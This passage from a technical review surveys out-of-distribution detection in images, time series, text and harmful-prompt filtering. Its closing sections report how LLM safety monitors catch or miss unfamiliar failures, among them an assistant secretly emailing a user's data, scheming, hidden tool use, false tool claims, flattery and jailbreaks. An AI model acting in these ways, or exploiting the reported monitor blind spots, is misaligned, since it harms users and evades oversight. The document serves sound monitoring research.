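The test also seems fairly easy, because none of the outlier sets consists of leaf photographs. Shah removed apple leaves with several diseases or a rare label, which would have been harder outliers. *Knowledge-guided multi-task learning with cascade out-of-distribution rejection for rice leaf disease diagnosis* has the same limitation to a greater degree, because its 1,000 outliers are photographs of cats and dogs.

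The study covers one network and one crop, and Shah reports no repeated runs, so the ten-point gap between independent outputs and outlier exposure may not be reliable. The results also depend on tuning, which Shah had to keep brief because all training ran on a single Apple M2 processor. Outlier exposure made the network uncertain about leaves too when the learning rate was too high. In early WOODS runs, validation accuracy fell by 20%. Shah fixed this by capping the weight of the penalty terms, slowing their adjustment and raising the permitted false-alarm rate from 5% to 10%.

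### Plankton and insects

Plankton classifiers help to monitor the sea, for example by detecting jellyfish that could clog a power station's cooling system. *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition* (Han, He and colleagues, 2025) divides the 92 categories of an image collection from Daya Bay, in southern China, into 54 categories of plankton as ID data, 26 related but less important categories as near-OOD data, and 12 categories of bubbles, body fragments and other particles as far-OOD data. Seven standard image datasets, such as CIFAR-10 and Places365, form another far-OOD group.

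They tested 22 post-hoc methods and reported FPR95 under both conventions. The table shows some of the results.

| Score | Related plankton | Related plankton, reverse FPR95 | Bubbles and particles | Standard image datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 35.3% | 18.9% | 37.3% | 47.4% |
| Energy score | 23.6% | 21.5% | 57.4% | 36.5% |
| ASH | 38.2% | 36.1% | 40.6% | 73.2% |
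| Nearest neighbours | 32.9% | 18.8% | 28.4% | 10.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 44.6% | 21.1% | 21.4% | 0.0% |
| ViM | 23.1% | 14.1% | 13.8% | 0.0% |

The ranking differs from the one on ImageNet-1K, where ViM had a lower near-OOD AUROC than the softmax baseline and ASH a higher one. On related plankton, ViM leads with an AUROC of 96.3%, while the baseline has 94.4% and ASH has 91.9%. Good results on an easy test can reveal little about performance on a harder one. The Mahalanobis distance detects every image from the standard datasets but misses 45% of the related plankton.

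These figures are somewhat optimistic because Han and colleagues trained nine networks and reported each method with the network that gave it the best results on the test data. ViM's results for related plankton and for the far-OOD groups came from different networks, whereas a monitoring system would normally use the same network for both.

ViM misses more OOD images when the limit on false alarms is stricter. When the threshold accepts 99% of ID images instead of 95%, ViM misses 64.3% of the related plankton and 45.6% of the bubbles and particles.

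Outliers are common in this application, where Han and colleagues note that most images are noise and valuable plankton are scarce. Suppose that 9,000 of 10,000 images show bubbles or particles. At a 5% false alarm rate, ViM accepts 950 of the 1,000 plankton images and about 1,240 of the 9,000 others, so more than half of the accepted images are noise. Contamination of the plankton count is then a greater risk than false alarms.

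Insects pose a problem similar to that of related plankton. *CUBE (2026)* describes unknown local species that share the wing shapes, textures and colours of known ones. Its method trains on auxiliary species as outliers because each tends to resemble only a few known species and can help mark the boundary around them.

### Time series

*Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni, 2026) tested detection on recordings instead of images, using 158 datasets of measurements such as heart signals, movements and sounds. Each dataset served in turn as the ID data. Other datasets of the same type were near-OOD, and datasets of all other types were far-OOD. For a heart-signal classifier, for example, the other heart-signal datasets were near-OOD.

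Their method, HyperTF, learns features from both the signal and its frequency spectrum, and scores them with Mahalanobis++. They tested outlier exposure by training on far outliers and testing on near ones, and vice versa, so that the training data didn't include the test outliers. The table gives the miss rate at a 5% false alarm rate. "Single" and "multiple" refer to the number of channels in each recording.

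| Method | Near, single | Near, multiple | Far, single | Far, multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperTF without outliers | 12.9% | 6.1% | 2.1% | 3.3% |
| HyperTF with outliers | 12.6% | 4.9% | 1.9% | 4.2% |
| HyperTF with outliers and MixOE | 12.5% | 4.9% | 1.9% | 3.0% |
| Standard outlier exposure | 72.6% | 76.1% | 69.2% | 69.3% |

For HyperTF, outliers of the other kind made little difference. They lowered the miss rate slightly in three of the four tests and raised it in the fourth, where MixOE, which adds variety by blending training examples, undid the increase. Outliers also lowered the F1 score for classifying ID data, from 82.5% to 79.1% for single-channel recordings and from 81.7% to 80.7% for multichannel ones.

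Standard outlier exposure did even worse on near outliers than an ordinary classifier, whose softmax score missed 67.0% and 62.5% of them. But Lunardi and colleagues tested it only with the softmax score, which works badly on these data. The choice of score mattered far more than access to outliers. Even on multichannel HyperTF features trained with outliers, the softmax score missed 84.6% of near outliers, while Mahalanobis++ missed 4.9%. The ordinary Mahalanobis distance, with neither outliers nor special training, missed 15.8% in single-channel data and 18.2% in multichannel data.

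The benchmark has two weaknesses that affect the error rates in opposite directions:

- Recordings from different datasets vary in length and number of channels. To fit them to one network, the researchers stretched or compressed the outliers and dropped or repeated channels. A detector may recognise traces of this processing, much as image detectors recognise resized pictures, which would make the miss rates too low.
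- Some datasets are versions of one another. FreezerRegularTrain and FreezerSmallTrain, for example, contain the same two classes and differ in the size of the training set. The published protocol treats every other dataset as OOD, so a detector that correctly accepts the twin gets a miss rate of about 95% on it. With about 11 datasets in the near-OOD group, this alone would add nearly nine points to the average for that ID dataset.

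### Medical images

Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, built three medical benchmarks from 14 datasets and tested 24 post-hoc methods on them:

- The cell benchmark asks whether a small crop of a tumour slide shows a dividing cell, a lookalike or neither. The near outliers come from other cancer types, some of them in dogs.
- The instrument benchmark identifies surgical tools in videos of gallbladder removals. The near outliers show instruments from other recordings and operations.
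- The brain benchmark separates MRI scans of healthy people from those of people with Alzheimer's disease. The near outliers include scans with strokes or tumours, and CT scans.

| Score | AUROC, cells | AUROC, instruments | AUROC, brain scans | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 55.9% | 50.2% | 53.5% | 91.7% |
| Energy score | 56.9% | 40.2% | 49.4% | 92.3% |
| ASH | 56.0% | 40.2% | 76.5% | 80.7% |
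| Nearest neighbours | 61.6% | 55.4% | 97.7% | 62.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 63.2% | 76.5% | 96.2% | 51.3% |
| ViM | 62.7% | 81.1% | 98.4% | 48.8% |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 91.8% | 97.1% | 99.5% | 12.0% |

All these figures are for near-OOD images. Gutbrod and colleagues define FPR95 at the point where the detector accepts 95% of ID data, which makes it the share of OOD images the detector misses. But they also treat OOD as the positive class, which would make it the share of ID images wrongly flagged as OOD. AUROC avoids this ambiguity, and the softmax and energy scores perform at about chance on it.

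The detector in the last row has by far the best results, but it uses outliers. It combines Mahalanobis distances from every layer of the network, using weights fitted on validation images that include outliers. It also seems to detect changes of equipment more than changes of disease. It separated the images almost perfectly when the OOD cancer type came from another scanner, laboratory and species, but did much worse on a cancer type from the same scanner and laboratory as the ID images. The early layers respond to colours and edges, which vary between scanners.

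Gutbrod and colleagues argue that a medical system should often flag a change of equipment, because a classifier trained on a few patients' scans may not work on images from another scanner. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, want a detector to accept familiar classes in a new style.

The instrument benchmark shows that a classifier can be more confident on OOD images than on ID images. When the classifier predicted "grasper", its average confidence was 79% on ID images and 94% on images from robotic surgery on pigs. The features of these unfamiliar instruments were close to those of graspers, so the logits did not distinguish them.

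Gutbrod and colleagues also compared the rankings with those on ImageNet. Feature-based methods did better on medical images and logit-based methods on natural ones. ASH, the best post-hoc method for near-OOD images in Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet-1K tests, came twelfth of the 24. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images vary less and have fewer classes, which may keep each class more compact in feature space, but they did not test this explanation.

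*SABRE* (Wisell and Sekeh, 2026) provides a more direct comparison because it uses the same CLIP model for natural images and colorectal tissue. The table shows AUROC for both. For natural images, the ID classes are 100 ImageNet classes and the outliers are plant photographs. For colorectal tissue, the ID classes are five tissue types and the outliers are other tissue types. Concept matching scores an image by its similarity to the names of the ID classes.

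| Score | Plants | Tissue |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 87.9% | 29.9% |
| Energy score | 98.5% | 43.6% |
| Concept matching | 97.7% | 31.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 93.1% | 79.6% |

The energy score performs best on plants but falls below chance on tissue, where only the Mahalanobis distance works among the four methods. None of the nine detectors in the study exceeded 55% on tissue from an unrelated source.

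The type of image is not the only cause. *CHILD* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used the same tissue collection with a ResNet-50 trained on the known tissue types, and the softmax score had an AUROC of 81.1%. The two studies divide the tissue types differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that confidence scores fail worst when the classifier has learned little about the subject.

Wisell and Sekeh propose that language-model agents choose the detector for each image. In their control, the agents' choices did not improve detection: choosing detectors at random with the same weights gave an AUROC of 76.6%, against 76.3% for the agents. The benefit came from the weights, which were based on a small labelled sample of the new data and allowed the system to ignore detectors that were worse than chance. Fifty labelled images were enough for this on the tissue data, but the sample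 has to include outliers.

### A physician's answers as outlier data

A hospital could obtain such labels by asking physicians about some of the cases. Ye and colleagues simulated this on four collections of skin and tissue images with unseen diseases or tissue types as outliers. Average FPR95 was 81.8% for the softmax score, 74.8% for the energy score and 72.6% for the best detector, which adapts to unlabelled inputs during use. (They do not say which class is positive.)

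The CHILD system asks a physician to review at most 5% of the cases, choosing those that the detector only narrowly accepts. It stores the features of each reviewed image and then raises or lowers the scores of later images that resemble it. This reduced average FPR95 from 72.6% to 60.3%. Choosing the cases at random reduced it to 62.5%, so most of the improvement came from having the physician's labels, not from how the cases were chosen.

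The gain also varied by tissue, with FPR95 falling from 51.3% to 22.4% on colorectal tissue but only from 78.1% to 77.2% on breast tissue. The simulation used dataset labels in place of physicians' answers, so it assumes that physicians answer immediately and are never wrong.

### Systems in use

Few reports give error rates for OOD detectors in actual use. The closest evidence comes from AI systems that screen retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease and reject images they cannot grade. Most of these rejections are due to poor image quality rather than new classes, but they have the same practical effect as an OOD alarm.

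*Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* covers 4,537 patients at 45 clinical sites. The algorithm rejected 947 images (20.9%) as ungradable for retinopathy, while human graders found 596 (13.1%) ungradable. Even if those 947 included all 596, the algorithm rejected 351 of the 3,941 images that the graders could grade. Its false-alarm rate was therefore at least 8.9%, above the 5% at which researchers usually compare detectors.

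The rate of ungradable images varies between clinics. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a review of these systems in clinical practice, reports rates from 3% to 24%. In one study, the AI refused 36% of images and the ophthalmologist 16%. Cataracts and small pupils were common causes, so the number of refusals depends on who attends the clinic. A patient whose images are refused gets no diagnosis or needs a referral.

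Tests on collected data cannot predict these numbers, because the researchers decide how many outliers to include. Wisell and Sekeh, for example, used 250 ID and 250 OOD images in each test. This split is reasonable for estimating AUROC, but it does not show how often a hospital will receive an unfamiliar tissue type.

Fixed test sets also leave out change over time. A threshold can be wrong from the start, even without a new camera or clinic. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection (2026)* reports that detectors calibrated on training images raised 1.94 times as many false alarms as intended, because the features of new ID images varied differently from those used in training. Updating the detector during use can correct for such differences, but if it stores accepted inputs as examples of ID data, each missed outlier makes it more likely to accept similar ones. The paper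 proves that, under some conditions, the share of outliers among the stored examples jumps once outliers exceed a critical proportion of the inputs.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on how people respond to it. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting (2026)* cites earlier work in which 86% to 99% of alerts from clinical monitoring systems were false. In a test of its own method on past patient records, 25% to 66% of alerts were correct, depending on their strength. The test could not measure how much the alerts would interrupt clinicians, or whether frequent false alerts would lead clinicians to dismiss correct ones too.

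## Tests on text and on prompts to language models

Researchers have adapted the same scores to text. A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and computes a feature vector for each, so a detector has to combine many vectors into a single score.

### Classifiers, summarisers and translators

In a diagnostic experiment on text, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on Multi-NLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, to decide whether one sentence implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. At a 5% false alarm rate, scores based on the classifier's uncertainty missed over 92% of inputs from two other datasets, while a random score would miss 95%. The classifier's uncertainty is about which label applies, which reveals little about where the sentences came from.

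Summarisers and translators have no classes, so an OOD input for them is text from a different kind of source than the training text. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) cites a summariser trained on BBC articles that often produced "All images are copyrighted" when given CNN articles.

A common detector averages the token vectors of a text and computes the Mahalanobis distance of the average. Averaging can hide the difference between ID and OOD texts. Suppose every ID text has one token at (1, 1) and one at (−1, −1), while every OOD text has one at (−1, 1) and one at (1, −1). Every text then has an average of (0, 0), so no score based on the average can separate ID from OOD texts.

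AP-OOD uses weighted averages instead. It learns several vectors w_j, and for each one it gives a token z a weight proportional to exp(β z · w_j). If z̄_j is the weighted average for the new text and μ_j is the same kind of average over all training tokens, the squared distance is

d² = Σ_j (w_j · z̄_j − w_j · μ_j)².

The example uses a single vector w = (1, 1) and β = 1. The ID tokens have products of 2 and −2 with w, and the weighting favours the first, so w · z̄ is 1.93. Both OOD tokens have a product of 0, so d² is 0 for ID texts and 3.7 for OOD texts. Setting β to zero gives all tokens equal weight and, if there are as many vectors as feature dimensions, reduces the formula to the ordinary Mahalanobis distance. Training makes the average distance of ID texts small, and an extra term stops the vectors from shrinking to zero.

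Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on a summariser trained on BBC articles. They first used no outliers in training, then added more and more texts from C4, a large collection of web pages. The table gives FPR95. Deep SVDD trains a network to map in-distribution texts close to a single point.

| Method | CNN and Daily Mail | Newsroom (38 publications) | Reddit posts | Chat dialogues | Mean |
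|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 99.4% | 88.5% | 51.3% | 3.1% | 60.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 92.2% | 64.0% | 2.4% | 0.2% | 39.7% |
| Deep SVDD | 74.2% | 36.1% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 27.8% |
| AP-OOD | 12.9% | 5.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.7% |
| AP-OOD with 10,000 outliers | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

AP-OOD's advantage was largest on news articles, which most resemble the training texts. Its AUROC rose as the number of outliers grew. With 10,000 outliers, an ordinary classifier trained to separate them from ID texts also had a mean FPR95 of 1.0%, so AP-OOD's pooling mattered much less.

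The result without outliers does not meet the strict definition of detection without outlier exposure, because Hofmann and colleagues used C4 texts to choose β and the number of vectors even when they trained on BBC articles alone. The mean FPR95 ranged from 4.0% to 25.4% over the values of β they searched, and even the highest is slightly lower than that of Deep SVDD.

Detection was much harder for translation from English to French. The mean FPR95 over eight test sets was 80.5% for the Mahalanobis distance and 75.3% for AP-OOD, both computed from the features of the English text. Adding 100,000 outliers from web pages lowered AP-OOD's mean to 49.4%, but, as with images, exposure to general outliers made detection worse on some subjects. FPR95 rose from 61.6% to 79.8% on medical texts and from 89.2% to 95.9% on legal texts, where detection was then about the same as with a random score.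 On the Koran, FPR95 fell from 91.1% to 11.6%.

AP-OOD also had a smaller advantage on Pythia-160M, a small model that generates text from left to right, as chatbots do. AP-OOD's mean FPR95 was 55.8%, compared with 59.3% for perplexity, which measures how improbable each token is, on average, according to the model.

### How Trust The Typical scores a prompt

Developers of language models also want to detect harmful prompts. They usually train a classifier, called a guard model, on examples of safe and harmful text. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) propose learning only from safe prompts and flagging whatever departs from them. They argue that nobody can list every attack in advance, and that attackers have to depart from normal language.

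The T3 detector uses three published models that turn a prompt into a vector, called an embedding, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar vectors. T3 scales each embedding to length one and compares it with the embeddings of m safe reference prompts.

The comparison uses two sets of balls. Around each safe prompt, T3 draws a ball that reaches its k-th nearest neighbour among the safe prompts. Around each new prompt, it draws a ball that reaches its k-th nearest neighbour among the other new prompts in the same batch. Four measures describe how a new prompt y relates to the safe ones:

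| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Precision | 1 if y lies in the ball of at least one safe prompt, otherwise 0 |
| Density | The number of safe prompts' balls that contain y, divided by km |
| Recall | The share of safe prompts that lie in y's own ball |
| Coverage | 1 if y's own ball contains at least one safe prompt, otherwise 0 |

Suppose embeddings are single numbers, k = 1, and the safe prompts lie at 0, 1 and 3. Their balls have radii of 1, 1 and 2. A new prompt at 1.5 lies in two of these balls, so its precision is 1 and its density is 2/3. A new prompt at 10 lies in none, so its precision and density are both 0. If these two new prompts make up the batch, the ball around 10 has a radius of 8.5 and contains only the safe prompt at 3, so the prompt at 10 has a recall of 1/3 and a coverage of 1.

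With three embedding models, T3 computes 12 numbers for each prompt. To learn which values are typical of safe prompts, it splits a set of them in half and computes the numbers by comparing one half with the other. It then fits a one-class model to the results, either a mixture of Gaussians or a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around most of the safe data. A prompt gets a high anomaly score if its 12 numbers are unlike those of safe prompts.

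Recall and coverage depend on the other prompts in the batch. Adding a third new prompt at 10.5 shrinks the ball around 10 to a radius of 0.5, and both measures fall to 0. A harmful prompt therefore looks more anomalous when the batch contains others like it, as it does in a test built from one collection of harmful texts. In deployment, harmful prompts may be rare and unlike one another, and a prompt scored by itself has no neighbours from which to set the radius.

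Much of T3's performance comes from these two measures. On four test sets, FPR95 was between 0.1% and 1.6% with all four measures, but between 21% and 35% with only precision and density. It is not known whether the full method would keep its advantage when harmful prompts arrive one at a time.

### The comparison with guard models

For their main claim in *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly and colleagues report an FPR95 of 2.0% for T3 on OffensEval, a collection of offensive tweets, and 75.2% for what they call the best baseline. They define the figure as a share of safe prompts, which would make it reverse FPR95.

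The published numbers do not fit that definition. In a test with 46 harmful and 250 safe prompts, T3's figure is 4.35%, which matches 2 of the 46 harmful prompts but no whole number of the 250 safe ones. In a test with 600 harmful and 1,500 safe prompts, one figure is 22.17%, which matches 133 of the harmful prompts but no whole number of the safe ones. The figures are therefore probably miss rates at a 5% false-alarm rate, and the table treats them that way.

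The 75.2% is also the result for DuoGuard, a guard model that was not the strongest competitor on this test. Perspective API, a commercial service that rates the toxicity of comments, had 51.7%. The table compares the better of T3's two versions with the best other method on each test set.

| Test set | T3 | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 2.0% | 51.7% (Perspective API) |
| Davidson (hate speech) | 3.5% | 10.7% (Perspective API) |
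| Civil Comments | 17.2% | 14.1% (Perspective API) |
| WildGuardMix, human-annotated | 36.6% | 59.9% (CIDER, adapted to text) |
| OR-Bench | 22.2% | 14.8% (Llama Guard) |
| BeaverTails | 78.5% | 72.7% (PolyGuard) |
| XSTest | 81.4% | 73.8% (Perspective API) |

T3's low miss rate on OffensEval may be due largely to the style of the tweets rather than their harmful content. The safe prompts come mainly from instruction datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly, where a typical prompt asks an assistant to explain or write something. A detector could separate these requests from tweets by style alone, but it would then flag harmless tweets too. This error would not show up in the test, which includes no harmless tweets. The guard models detect harmful content, so the difference in style does not help them.

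The same problem affects T3's results on specialised subjects and other languages. T3 missed under 1% of prompts that violated policies on computer code or human resources, but those prompts also differed in subject from the general safe ones. Its AUROC stayed between 97.7% and 98.2% on harmful prompts in 14 languages, although Ganguly and colleagues describe its safe data as English. A detector that flagged every prompt not written in English would also do well on the non-English prompts. Language cannot be the whole explanation, since AUROC was 98.0% on the English prompts, but differences in style could still contribute.

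T3's error rate also depends on the choice of embedding. When Ganguly and colleagues repeated the OffensEval test with larger embedding models, the FPR95 of the T3 version that had reached 2.0% rose to about 40%. They conclude that T3's advantage does not depend on the embedding, and T3 did still beat the other OOD detectors.

### Tests with more similar prompts

WildGuardMix contains prompts written to manipulate a model as well as openly harmful ones. The safe half of the test again comes from the instruction datasets, and Ganguly and colleagues count every manipulative prompt as harmful, even those labelled harmless. The miss rate of 36.6% therefore partly measures how well T3 recognises unusual prompts.

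OR-Bench controls better for differences between datasets because its safe and harmful prompts come from the same benchmark. The safe prompts sound dangerous enough that language models sometimes refuse them. T3 learned from 3,500 of the safe prompts and was tested on 1,500 others and 600 harmful ones. The version with the lower miss rate had an AUROC of 91.1%, so T3 can detect more than a difference between datasets. But its FPR95 was 22.2%, about eleven times the figure for OffensEval. Llama Guard missed fewer harmful prompts without learning from the benchmark's safe examples.

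Ganguly and colleagues tested methods on HH-RLHF, a dataset of paired responses in which people chose the better of the two. They treated the chosen responses as safe and the rejected ones as harmful, and every method performed close to chance. The responses in a pair often differed by only a few words, and many "safe" ones contained profanity. A rejected response can also be merely less helpful, so this test shows little about detecting harm.

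T3's reported results are better on HILL, a set of 46 harmful requests disguised as students' questions. It missed two of them at the 95% threshold. With so few prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 1% to 15%. The safe prompts came from Dolly, so the wording shared by the disguises could also have made the harmful requests easy to detect.

### Unusual prompts and harmful prompts

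A prompt can be unusual without being harmful. For example, a user might ask for a lentil soup recipe in Latin, written as a legal contract. Few safe prompts resemble this request, so a detector trained only on safe prompts may flag it.

A harmful prompt can also look ordinary. Another user asks for a polite email in which a bank tells customers to reply with their passwords. The prompt resembles ordinary requests for business emails, so the detector may accept it, even though the email would help the user steal money.

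Every detector built from ID data alone relies on an assumption about outliers, and T3 works well only if harmful prompts are rarely worded like safe ones. That is a reasonable assumption for attacks that hide a request in a cipher, but much less so for plain questions. This may explain T3's high miss rates on BeaverTails and XSTest, which contain many plainly worded harmful questions.

More safe examples can reduce false alarms on unusual prompts, but they do not solve the problem of harmful prompts that look ordinary. A larger set of business emails would make the request for the bank's email look more familiar. To catch it, a monitor needs some knowledge of what makes a request harmful.

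### Monitors for unfamiliar failures

A guard model has such knowledge, but it may not recognise kinds of harm absent from its training. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, May 2026) tested whether OOD detectors can help. Its benchmark, MOOD, covers an assistant's responses as well as users' prompts.

Existing guard models were trained on many kinds of failure, so Feng and colleagues trained their own on 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, leaving out seven kinds of failure to use for testing. In one of these, an assistant secretly emails a user's data to a stranger before answering whether 17 is a prime number.

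They added two detectors fitted to safe conversations. One measures perplexity, and the other measures the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's features at the last token. The combined score is

S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ S_OOD(x),

where high values indicate a problem. They chose the largest λ that did not reduce the share of familiar unsafe conversations caught, so the choice used none of the seven unfamiliar kinds. The table gives the share of failures caught by a monitor built on Gemma 2 9B, when the threshold flags 1% of familiar safe conversations.

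| Failure | Guard model | With Mahalanobis | With Mahalanobis and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| False claims about tool use | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure computer code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
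| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Advice meant to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Mean of the seven unfamiliar kinds | 31.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

(The published averages, 38.8% for the guard model and 45.7% with both detectors, are higher because they include the familiar unsafe conversations.)

The guard model alone missed most unfamiliar failures. Adding the detectors helped, but the combination still missed about 61% of them. The gain also varied with the underlying model. Adding both detectors to a guard model with 1.5 billion parameters raised its mean to 29.9%, slightly above the 28.5% of a guard model about 20 times larger in the same family. With the largest Gemma model, they added only 0.4 points.

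A score that used no safety labels did much worse on its own. Feng and colleagues asked a model trained only to follow instructions how certain it was that a conversation met a set of written rules, and this uncertainty score caught 7.1% of the unfamiliar failures.

Most of the gain from the Mahalanobis distance depended on the guard model's training. When the distance was computed from the original Gemma model's features, the combined monitor caught 32.1% of unfamiliar failures instead of 38.1%. The detector was fitted only to safe conversations, but the guard model had been trained on both safe and unsafe ones.

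Perplexity did little to detect failures involving tools because it is averaged over the whole conversation. A false claim about a tool may occupy only a few tokens, so it has little effect on the average. AP-OOD addresses this weakness in summaries, but MOOD does not test AP-OOD.

Training the guard model on more kinds of failure, which resembles outlier exposure, helped unevenly. Feng and colleagues added six of the seven kinds to its training data and tested it on the seventh. The share it caught rose from 37.1% to 81.6% for scheming conversations, but only from zero to 1.9% for insecure code.

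They also measured how often the monitors flag unusual but harmless text by translating 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them. Adding perplexity raised this to 10.9%, and adding the Mahalanobis distance instead raised it to 98.4%. If one in 100 harmless conversations were as unusual as these, the Mahalanobis version would flag about 2% of all harmless conversations, twice its 1% target.

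Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the Mahalanobis detector reduced the share flagged to 7.6% without lowering the average share of failures caught. Developers can therefore correct a known source of false alarms with few examples, but someone has to confirm that the flagged conversations are harmless. Each new kind of unusual conversation may need the same treatment.
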